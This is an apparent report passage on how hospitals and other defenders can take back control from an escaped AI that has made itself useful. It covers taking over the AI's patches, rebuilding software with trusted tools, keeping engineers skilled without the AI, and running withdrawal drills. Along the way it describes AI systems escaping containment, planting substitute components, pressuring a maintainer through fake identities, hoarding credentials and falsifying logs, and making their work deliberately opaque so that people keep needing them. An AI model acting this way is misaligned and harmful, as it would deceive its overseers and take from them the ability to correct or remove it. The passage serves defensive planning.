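Anthropic owns both Bun and the model, so it has no reason to extort itself by withholding the model's help. A company that copied the method with another company's model would be in a weaker position. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that the model was temporarily unavailable because of American export controls. It also names two conditions for repeating Bun's success: an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. A hospital that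 needed an escaped AI to repair its software would often have neither.

### What a hostile author could add

A hostile AI that wanted to be needed would have to do very little that hurried programmers don't already do. It could respond to a request to fix the pump server by sending the 6,000-line module with a respectable reason. It could leave the number 512 unexplained, or explain it falsely, so that engineers who later needed a higher limit would get it wrong and come back for help. It could read the pump maker's published plans and choose a limit that the next update would exceed. It could also make this month's patch rely on last month's, so that nobody could replace either one alone.

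Defenders would have trouble proving that any of this was deliberate, but they don't need to, because the remedy for an opaque patch is the same whether its author was malicious or careless. Intent matters more for what else the code might contain. A malicious author could have added a back door, which is easier to hide in 6,000 lines than in 40.

A human contributor has already used years of useful work to get a back door into XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools that almost every Linux system includes. Lasse Collin had maintained the tools for years, largely alone and unpaid. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches. In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Many investigators suspect that those accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin gave Jia Tan more and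 more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, from February and March 2024, contained a back door. On some Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard service for logging in to a machine remotely. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in files that looked like test data. The script that unpacked it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where reviewers would normally look. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to the back door, and announced it on 29 March. By then the back door had spread mainly to test versions of Linux distributions.

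The distributions then had to decide which earlier version to return to. The programmer Joey Hess counted at least 750 contributions from Jia Tan and urged Debian, one of the largest distributions, to return to a version from before Jia Tan's involvement. Debian instead went back to 5.4.5, which had no known back door but included some of Jia Tan's work. Collin took the project back, reviewed the code and published a clean version in May. He could do that because he had written most of the program and still understood it. If he had left and only Jia Tan had known the code, removing the back door would have taken much longer.

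An AI might try the same approach. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but that the maintainer had refused.

### Asking for the reasoning and writing another fix

The hospital should start taking over a patch while the AI is still cooperating, because only the AI can explain what it did. Engineers should ask it to describe the flaw and give an input that triggers it. They should also ask why the fix works, which other fixes the AI rejected, and what future changes would break the fix. In the pump example, the AI should include longer messages among those changes.

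They should treat every answer as a claim to test. They can run the triggering input on an isolated copy of the unpatched server to confirm that the flaw exists. They can test an explanation by using it to make a prediction. For example, if the AI says the space in memory holds 1,024 bytes, they can lift the limit on the copy and send messages of two sizes. A 1,000-byte message should do no harm, and a 1,100-byte message should overrun the space.

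Once the hospital's engineers understand the flaw, they may not need the AI's patch. An engineer who has not seen the patch should try to write a fix from the description alone. This keeps the AI's structure, and anything hidden in it, out of the new code. The team can then send many messages to both versions and investigate every difference in behavior, which may expose a mistake in the hospital's fix or something odd in the AI's. Emsisoft did something similar after the attack on Ireland's health service, when it took the key from the criminals' decryption tool and used it in its own software.

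The hospital can use the AI's patch against the attack while its engineers write their own fix. The engineers may lose interest once the emergency has passed, so the hospital should set a date for removing the patch when it installs it. The engineers might also use a commercial AI to help write their fix. That could be sensible, since they can hold the company responsible, but they would still need to understand the result.

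### Cutting the patch down

If nobody at the hospital can write a separate fix in time, or the flaw is too subtle, the engineers should look for the smallest part of the AI's work that solves the problem. They start from the old module and carry over pieces of the new one, testing after each step whether the attack still works. If half of the changes are enough to stop the attack, they discard the other half and divide what is left again. In 1999, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller published a systematic version of this search, called delta debugging, to find which of many changes had broken a program. In the pump example, it might reduce the 6,000 lines to something close to the 40-line patch.

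The engineers may discard something they need. Suppose pumps can split a long message into several parts, and the AI's module checks the total length. A reduced patch that checks each part separately would stop the original attack and pass the test, but an attacker could still get in by sending many short parts. The engineers should ask the AI what each discarded piece was for, and test the reduced version with unusual inputs as well as the original attack. Tests can still miss faults, as they missed 19 in Bun, which had far more tests than most hospitals will ever have.

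If the patch can't be made smaller, either the repair really is large or the AI has made the patch's parts depend on each other. In both cases, the hospital should record a long replacement time for it.

### Rebuilding it with trusted tools

The engineers have so far been reading source code, but computers run the machine code that a compiler makes from it. If the AI supplied the finished program, that program may contain harmful code that the source code does not, so the engineers should build the program from source themselves. In the XZ case, building from the public repository instead of the packaged release would have left out the script that activated the back door.

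Building it themselves helps only if the tools they use are sound. "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, describes a compiler that recognises two particular programs. When it compiles the Unix login program, it makes it accept a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads that source will find nothing wrong, but using the existing compiler to build a new one from it will produce another corrupted compiler.

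David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a test for this attack, which he called diverse double-compiling and published in 2005. It needs a second compiler from an unrelated source. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $T$ the second compiler, and write $T(s)$ for the program that $T$ makes from $s$. The engineers compile the source with $T$, and then use the result to compile the same source again:

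$$B = T(s), \qquad C = B(s)$$

$B$ will not match $A$ byte for byte, because different compilers produce different machine code. But if $T$ worked correctly, $B$ behaves as the source code specifies. An untampered $A$ built from $s$ by an earlier copy of itself also behaves that way, so $A$ and $B$ should produce identical output when they compile $s$. $C$ should therefore match $A$ exactly. If $A$ contains Thompson's tricks, $C$ will lack them and differ from $A$.

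The second compiler only has to compile this source correctly and not contain the same tricks. Wheeler later applied the method to the widely used GNU C compiler, with Intel's compiler as the second one. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a date that the compiler writes into its output, so engineers have to remove such causes first. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code. If someone put a back door in the source, it will be in both versions, and the engineers still have to find it by reading the source.

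Few hospitals would run Wheeler's test themselves, but a hospital can apply the same idea with less work. Two teams can build the patch on separate machines, using tools installed from copies made before the AI appeared, and compare the results. They should take the same care with every component the build downloads. Otherwise the build could include a substitute like the one OpenAI's agents planted in the July incident.

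### What a proof would settle

A capable AI might offer a mathematical proof that its patch is correct. If the proof is written to be machine-checked, a fairly small program called a proof checker can confirm every step. The hospital could then run its own checker without having to trust the AI or follow its reasoning. A proof can also cover every possible input, while a test covers only one at a time.

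A proof only establishes that the patch does what the specification requires. If the specification for the pump server requires only that no message ever overruns the space in memory, a patch that throws away every message meets it. The hospital also has to specify that genuine messages get through, and which messages are genuine. People have to write or at least understand the specification themselves, because an AI that wrote both the patch and the specification could prove something true but useless.

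Proofs also depend on assumptions. In 2009, researchers in Australia reported a machine-checked proof that the C source code of seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, so it would not rule out Thompson's attack, though later work extended it to the machine code.

A proof also doesn't show that people can maintain the code. The seL4 researchers needed about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, and about 20 person-years of work. When the pump maker lengthens its messages, the old proof will still be valid for the old specification, but that specification will no longer describe what the hospital needs. Someone then has to change the specification, the code and the proof. A team that can do all three is better off than one with only tests, because the checker will reject any change that breaks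 the proven property. A team that can't may be more dependent on the AI than before, because it has a proof to maintain as well as a patch.

### Giving it to people who have never seen it

To find out whether it has taken over the patch, the hospital can ask a second team to change it. The team gets the source code, the notes and the tests, but no help from the AI or from the engineers who worked on the patch. The second phase of the experiment by Borg and colleagues is a good model. The hospital should choose a change that could plausibly be needed, such as accepting 530-byte messages, and record how long the team takes.

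The time the team takes is an estimate of how long the hospital would need to adapt the patch without the AI. If the team takes three days, the hospital can enter three days in its register of what it has taken from the AI. If the team gives up after two weeks, the hospital has not taken over the patch, even if the first group of engineers thought they understood it well. Old hospital software may be hard for anyone to change, so the team should also try a similar task on code that people wrote for the same system. If both tasks take a week, the difficulty comes from the system rather than the AI.

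One task shows only that the team can make that kind of change. A second task could be moving the patch to a newer operating system, and a third could be repairing it after a colleague deliberately breaks it. The result will also go out of date as people leave or forget how to program without AI, so the hospital should repeat the exercise.

Throughout the takeover, the hospital needs a version of the software to return to. The obvious choice is the one from before the AI touched it. That version still has the original flaw, so the hospital should plan how to run it safely, perhaps by disconnecting the pump server from the internet and having nurses check the pumps in person. If the AI's module has changed how the server stores its records, the old software may not be able to read anything written since, so engineers should restore it on a spare machine and test whether it can read the current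 records. Debian's difficulty over XZ shows the value of keeping a copy that predates all of the untrusted author's work, because any later copy may contain other changes by that author.

If the second team can't change the patch and nobody can write another, the hospital may still have good reason to keep it, since removing it would let the attackers back in. The hospital should then treat the patch as a service the AI provides, and start replacing the whole pump server with a product that someone else can maintain.

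## Keeping people who can do the work without the AI

Replacing a pump server, or adapting a patch that the AI wrote, takes engineers who can work without the AI. A hospital may have enough of them when it first accepts an escaped AI's help and too few a year later, even though nobody decided to get rid of them. The engineers stop practising the work the AI has taken over, and new recruits never learn it. Some experienced staff retire, and managers move others to more urgent jobs, so the team loses whatever they knew but never wrote down.

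### Taking over when the work is hardest

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants where an automatic system controls the process and a human operator watches it. The operator takes over only when something has gone wrong and the process is hardest to control. This requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the process by hand every day. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, in a few steps. Someone out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and can't easily tell whether the readings are swinging because of the fault or because of their own last correction.

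The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that. If an AI defends a hospital's network, an engineer might remember how to configure a firewall but not know which rules the AI changed last night.

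Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Many of the people watching automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, but their successors never would. She doubted that classes could fill the gap, because people understand and remember little of what they are taught about a process unless they also practise controlling it. Reliable automation makes this worse because operators rarely need to take over. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. A hospital that relied on an escaped AI whose help never failed might likewise need to invest heavily in training staff to work without it.

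Bainbridge based her argument on earlier research on plant operators and pilots, and she did not measure how quickly people lose skills. Recent studies of people working with AI give some figures, but their results conflict.

### Skills that fade

The best-known figures come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Because the AI ran only on some days, the researchers could compare how the same doctors worked without it in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

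Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, so the case for it depends heavily on this one study. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find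 fewer adenomas, and the new patients may have had fewer to find. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. If lost skill explains the whole drop, the AI made up for less than half of it. That is possible, but a change in patients or workload seems at least as likely. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

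*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The study counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
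| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. However, the figures don't rule out a drop of about a quarter in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the findings disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. AI may therefore make doctors less attentive only while they are used to having it, and they may recover once it is gone. That would help defenders who shut an AI down.

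But these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, and the AI only pointed things out to them. A security team that hands its monitoring to an AI stops doing the job altogether, which is more like learning a skill and then not practicing it. In 1998, the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled earlier experiments of that kind. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice they performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse. That would put the average person below roughly nine in ten of those who had just finished training. People lost more of their ability at mental tasks than at physical ones.

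### Skills that nobody learns

People can usually relearn a skill faster than a beginner can learn it. A hospital whose staff never had the skill has to train them from the beginning, and it needs someone who can teach them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects programmers who are learning something new. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

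Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, than those who didn't. That is about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, and Anthropic reports averages of 50% and 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster, but all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Finding errors is much of what defenders would have to do after taking over from an AI.

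Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
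| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the high scorers might have learned more with any method. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap lasted.

Other research from 2026 gives some support. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people asked an AI for help more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The researchers had tested everyone beforehand, but people still chose whether to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests. Users who practised in a style that the researchers associate with AI tended to improve more slowly,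 except those linked to teams for two major international contests. The researchers think those contests, which test people without AI, select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

Some beginners may learn more with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked at the later work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI.

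None of these studies followed security engineers, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) does not claim that AI has been proved to erode learning on a large scale. It explains that experiments can measure learning but only in small groups, while workplace data cover many people but mostly record how they use skills they already have. A hospital's records could easily have the same limitation, showing how many security alerts the team closed with the AI's help but not whether a new recruit could close one alone.

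### Fogbank and the Astute submarines

Governments have lost skills and paid to get them back even without AI. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. The United States stopped making it in 1989 and later needed more to refurbish the warheads. By then, the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, lacked the knowledge, experts and buildings to make it, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office. Fox News quoted the auditors as explaining that the agency had kept few records in the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

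NNSA spent $69 million dealing with problems in making Fogbank, a warhead material. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late and 19 years after Fogbank production had stopped. An official told the Los Angeles Times that all the problems with Fogbank had been resolved (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*).

Better records might not have been enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory explained in 2009 that the first new batches were faulty even though engineers had followed the old process. Modern cleaning methods removed an impurity that the original material had needed to work. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its importance.

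The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to press reports that blamed the delay on lost expertise, arguing that the auditors had found terrible management instead. The auditors did find a good deal of mismanagement. NNSA knew that Fogbank was one of the programme's biggest risks and planned to practise in a small pilot plant while it built a new factory, but it opened the factory about a year late and did not use the pilot plant as planned. NNSA might have relearned the process for less than $69 million if it had followed its plan, but it would not have had to relearn it if it had kept people who could make Fogbank.

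Britain lost some of its ability to design nuclear submarines in a similar way. Its designers did most of their work on the Vanguard class in the 1980s, and the government did not order the next class, Astute, until 1997. Nearly nine years passed between the launch of the last Vanguard boat in 1998 and the launch of HMS Astute in 2007. *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (2011), a study of what went wrong by the research organisation RAND, reports that many experienced designers and shipyard workers had left during the gap. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its own technical staff and handed more responsibility to a contractor with little experience of running such a project.

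In 2003, the ministry agreed to pay about £430 million more, and the builder, BAE Systems, accepted a loss of £250 million. The two also brought in experienced designers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. By late 2009, the first three boats were 57 months late and about £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget. Lost skill caused only part of the delay and overrun. The original price had also been too low, and the designers were struggling with new software. Britain was fortunate that an ally still had the skill. If every hospital had handed the same work to the same AI, none could lend the others people who still knew how to do it.

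### Whether there is time to forget

These gaps lasted years, but an escaped AI might be at large for only a few weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI had most of its containment measures in place less than three weeks after its agents first escaped. Arthur and colleagues found little loss of skill over short periods, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss even after months with AI. If defenders can remove the AI within a month, an experienced engineer will not forget how to secure a network, and a large programme to keep skills from fading would waste money.

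Still, defenders can lose a working team much faster than its members lose their skills. A hospital that no longer needs people to watch its network at night may move them to other work the same day. It can recall them within days if they still work there, but not if they were contractors who have taken other jobs. Their knowledge of the network also goes out of date almost immediately, because the AI keeps changing the network. After three weeks away, they would be like Bainbridge's operators, who have to take over a plant without knowing what it has been doing.

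The engineers may also be out of practice before the escaped AI arrives. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI already wrote most of the code. If a hospital's staff used commercial AI for three years before the hospital accepted an escaped AI's help, any estimate of how much practice they have lost has to include those three years.

People may never have been able to do some of the AI's work. If the AI checks every message on the network in a fraction of a second, no amount of practice would let a team do the same by hand. The hospital instead needs people who can use a cruder method, such as running the infusion pumps without a network. That skill is easy to neglect while the better method is working.

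A standoff can also last much longer than anyone planned, either because dormant copies of the AI survive, as Gruetzemacher warns, or because shutting it down would do too much harm. The defenders' remaining skills then have more time to fade, which makes the next attempt to end the standoff harder.

The timescale objection is largely right that staff won't forget how to do the work in a short emergency. In the first few weeks, a hospital should concentrate on keeping its team together and its knowledge of the network current. Regular practice matters more if the AI is still there after a few months, or if the staff already relied heavily on other AI before the emergency.

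### A team that works without the AI

The most direct protection is to keep some engineers doing the work without the AI. They should have real work. Bainbridge thought people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. A group of ten hospitals could let these engineers defend one hospital's network without the AI. That network will probably be less secure than the others, so the group should choose one where an intrusion would do limited harm, such as that of an outpatient clinic that handles no emergencies.

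Everyone else needs some practice too. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving. Engineers could take turns hiding faults in a copy of the hospital's network for colleagues to find. This would also give them practice at finding errors, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin's AI users did worst.

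The hospital will have to enforce the rule against using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers recruited these participants online, and engineers may be more conscientious about their own jobs. But a busy engineer has more reason to break the rule than someone doing a one-hour test. Practice machines that can't reach any AI would remove the temptation.

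New recruits should learn the basic work by hand, and the hospital should count them as part of its reserve only after they pass a test without AI. They could still ask a commercial AI to explain concepts, as the better scorers in the coding experiment did. They should not learn from the escaped AI, which could teach them something subtly wrong about the systems they would need to take back from it.

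Experienced staff should write down how they do their jobs and test the notes on a newcomer. The writer watches without helping and adds to the notes wherever the newcomer gets stuck. This has to happen while the writer still works there. But as Fogbank shows, a process may depend on something that even its experts haven't noticed. The hospital can guard against that only by occasionally carrying out the whole process, such as rebuilding a server from scratch.

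Managers will be tempted to cut the team because it will look slow beside colleagues who use the AI. The team therefore needs its own staffing budget, and nobody should be able to reassign its members without the agreement of whoever is responsible for containing the AI. The hospital should judge them on how quickly they could take over from the AI, not on how much they produce. In 2007, RAND similarly advised the US Navy either to start its next submarine design early and spread out the work, or to keep more designers than current projects needed.

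Status also affects whether people are willing to work without the AI. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. People who are proud of a skill may want to use it, and a hospital could probably find volunteers to work without the AI if the jobs paid well and could lead to promotion.

### What ten engineers would cost

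Suppose a group of hospitals has 50 engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, and an escaped AI defends its network. All the figures here are invented. An engineer who works without the AI gets half as much done, so keeping 10 engineers on unaided work costs the group

$$10 \times \$200{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \$1 \text{ million a year}$$

in lost output. If the AI goes, the group loses $2 million a month until engineers restore the defences. That takes 60 engineer-months of work. Engineers who are out of practice need six months of retraining before they can help, or three months if the 10 who are in practice spend half their time teaching them.

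With no reserve, all 50 engineers retrain for six months and then finish the work in 1.2 months. If the reserve only does repairs, its 10 members finish the work alone in six months, just as their colleagues finish retraining. If they spend half their time teaching, they complete 15 engineer-months of work in the first three months, and all 50 engineers then finish the remaining 45 in 0.9 months.

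| Reserve | Replacement time | Loss while the defences are down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 months | $14.4 million |
| 10 engineers, repairing only | 6 months | $12 million |
| 10 engineers, teaching half the time | 3.9 months | $7.8 million |

The reserve is worth much more if its members teach. If they do, it saves $6.6 million when the AI is lost, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of losing the AI is above about 15%. If they only do repairs, that chance has to be above about 42%. Defenders who intend to shut down an escaped AI within the year should put the chance close to 100%. A hospital that only fears losing a commercial supplier might put it below 15%, and could reasonably keep a smaller team.

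The shorter replacement time may also determine whether defenders shut the AI down at all. In the earlier worked example, they left it on if replacing it would take more than 6.5 months. By that standard, the group with no reserve would leave it on, but the group whose reserve could teach would switch it off.

Teaching might help less than this. If it cut retraining only to five months, replacement would take 5.7 months and the saving would fall to $3 million. The example also assumes that 50 engineers can share the work efficiently, which is rare in software. If only 20 could usefully work at once, replacement would take 9 months with no reserve, 6 months if the reserve only did repairs and 5.25 months if it also taught. The reserve would then matter more, but teaching would add little.

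For the same $1 million a year, all 50 engineers could instead spend one day a week working without the AI. If that kept everyone in practice, they could start at once and finish in 1.2 months, far better than any result in the table. But one day a week may not be enough, and a busy department will tend to skip it. To guard against this, the group could keep five permanent posts and have the other 45 engineers work without the AI for half a day a week, for about $950,000 a year. If it also rotated people through the permanent posts, more of them would learn the network well enough to run it.

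## Testing and carrying out a withdrawal

A hospital group can estimate how long its engineers would take to replace an escaped AI, but it won't know whether the estimate is right until it tries to manage without the AI. A planned test is a better way to find out than an emergency. The Afghan air force relied on American mechanics to keep its aircraft flying, and found out how it would manage without them when they went home during a war.

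### An air force without its mechanics

The United States spent nearly $90 billion over two decades on Afghanistan's army, police and air force. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, describes the air force as these forces' greatest advantage over the Taliban. But contractors did most of the maintenance on most of its aircraft, and the Pentagon budgeted more than $700 million for contractor support in 2020. The air force's American advisers told SIGAR that it could not sustain itself without this help.

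SIGAR sent the warning to the Pentagon in January 2021, months before President Biden announced the full withdrawal. PBS's *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout* (2022) explains that the public could not read it for another year. According to TOLOnews, another inspector general forecast in early 2021 that no type of aircraft would stay combat effective for more than a few months without the contractors.

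The contractors left in May and June. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021) gives SIGAR's figures for the share of two fleets that was ready to fly:

| | April and May 2021 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk helicopters | 77% | 39% |
| AC-208 light attack aircraft | 93% | 63% |

At the end of June, 25 Afghan helicopters were in other countries for repair. Cunningham and Windrem's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?* quotes a former senior Afghan officer who said that 60% of the Black Hawks were out of action within months and that nobody had a plan to bring them back.

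The mechanics' departure was only one cause of the drop in readiness. The Taliban were on the offensive, and the air force carried out 491 attacks on them in June. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*, SIGAR said only that the fighting and the withdrawal together appeared to have reduced readiness. SIGAR blames the government's fall in August on a collapse in morale, corruption and constant changes of commanders, as well as on grounded aircraft. The Pentagon disputes some of SIGAR's conclusions.

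The case shows more clearly how long replacement can take. In 2016, the Pentagon decided to replace the Afghan air force's Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters, which Afghans knew how to repair, with American Black Hawks. The Pentagon estimated that Afghans could have taken over all maintenance by 2019 with Mi-17s, but not until 2030 with Black Hawks. More than two years after the decision, there was still no course to teach Afghans to maintain the new helicopters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and SIGAR recommended creating one. In February 2020, when the air force was still about ten years from self-sufficiency, the United States agreed with the Taliban to leave within 14 months.

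The supplier here was an ally, and nothing suggests that anyone made the aircraft hard to maintain on purpose. Even so, its gift of excellent helicopters added eleven years to the replacement time, about as much as a hostile supplier that wanted to be needed could have hoped for.

### Listing what depends on the AI

Afghan soldiers on the ground suffered too. They relied on aircraft because they could not move supplies quickly enough by road, and units complained that they were short of ammunition, food and water. A list of the mechanics' duties would have included engines and rotor blades, but not the soldiers who depended on that work for ammunition.

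A hospital could make the same mistake if it listed only what it had accepted from an escaped AI. To find the real shutdown cost, it should start from what it does for patients and work backwards. For each function, engineers ask what software, accounts, data and people it needs, and what those need in turn, until they reach something that doesn't involve the AI. They then name a fallback, which is whatever staff would use on the first day without the AI. Part of an invented list might look like this:

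| Function | What the AI does for it | Fallback | How long the fallback can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump alarms | Filters traffic to the pump server | Nurses check the pumps in person | 5 days |
| Laboratory results | Runs the network that carries them | Porters carry paper copies | 2 weeks |
| Drug dispensing | Wrote a patch that nobody else understands | A spare machine with the old software, kept offline | Until the supplier's next update |

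The last column is easy to overlook. Nurses can check every pump by hand for a few days, but they will be exhausted within a week, so the hospital has five days to arrange a better solution.

Staff will not remember everything, so engineers should compare the list with records of which machines contact the AI and which accounts it uses. But those records may be incomplete or falsified. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals. It creates so many login credentials for itself that nobody has a full inventory of its access, and it sends its operator false logs that show nothing wrong. Engineers should therefore collect some records on equipment that the AI has never been able to reach.

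The list should also name the AI behind each fallback. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* points out that a company can buy from several suppliers and still find that they all rely on the same model or cloud service.

Operators need a fallback as well as the ability to switch the AI off. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion article in South Africa's *Mail & Guardian*, distinguishes human override, the power to stop an AI, from operational fallback, the ability to carry on afterwards. If operators have stopped practising and other sources of information have disappeared, switching the AI off may only take away something they need.

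Some fallbacks depend on particular people. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call back retired programmers to keep unemployment payments running, because the systems used COBOL, which few younger programmers had learned. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) uses the case to argue for a paid reserve of workers who requalify regularly and take part in drills. The states had no guarantee that the retired programmers would be able and willing to help. A hospital should keep a list of the people its fallback depends on, with their telephone numbers, and call them periodically to check that they could still come.

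National governments seem to lack such lists as well. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025), describes four exercises in which current and former officials and analysts played the American president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players later learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's networks. The agents supplied nothing that anyone needed, so the exercises produced no findings about cutting off an AI that people rely on.

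The players wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it, but they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. They asked for ways to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, for manual backups, and for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and the public. Defenders would want all of these before cutting off a helpful AI, and a hospital can prepare most of them itself.

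### Running a withdrawal drill

A hospital can't be sure its fallbacks work until it tries them in a withdrawal drill. It should begin by switching off the AI's help on a copy of its systems that isn't used to treat patients. It can then switch off the help for one real function, first for an hour and later for a day, and eventually for several functions at once. Before each drill, doctors should decide what would make them stop it, such as a pump alarm that nobody answers within two minutes.

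Engineers should cut the AI's connection themselves. Asking the AI to pause would give it notice and would also test its obedience, which engineers can't rely on in a real withdrawal.

Someone should write down what happens and when. Suppose the hospital switches off the filter that protects its pump server, and the record reads as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Engineers block the AI, and the pump server stops receiving messages |
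| 9:40 | A nurse notices a missing alarm |
| 10:10 | Nurses begin checking every pump in person |
| 13:30 | Engineers get their own filter running, and alarms return |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | Engineers finish checking that the new filter lets every genuine alarm through |

Patients had no working alarms and no extra checks for 70 minutes. This was the most dangerous part of the day and the easiest to fix, since someone only has to tell the nurses at once. The service was back after four and a half hours, but staff could not rely on it for 30 hours. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends setting separate targets for restoring a service and for restoring trust in it. A hospital that recorded only the four and a half hours would underestimate how long recovery takes.

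The record should also include work that slowed down without stopping. The Mail & Guardian article proposes that control rooms sometimes run with part of their AI unavailable, so that operators learn which decisions take longer, which need extra approval and which operations they must suspend. In a hospital, surgeons might keep working but cancel a third of their scheduled procedures because scans arrive late.

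A hospital can pass a separate drill for each function and still be unable to cope with a real shutdown. Suppose checking the pumps by hand takes six extra nurses, carrying laboratory results takes five, and the hospital can spare eight. It has enough staff for either task alone, but a real shutdown would require eleven people at once. After the single drills go well, the hospital therefore has to test the functions together, perhaps one ward at a time.

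The results also matter to whoever would have to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will authorise drastic measures more readily if they know the harm will be manageable. He has no data for this, though it fits the RAND exercises, where players asked for estimates of side effects before they would commit. A drill that goes badly could make leaders more reluctant, but with good reason, and they would know which fallback to repair first.

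### How a drill can mislead

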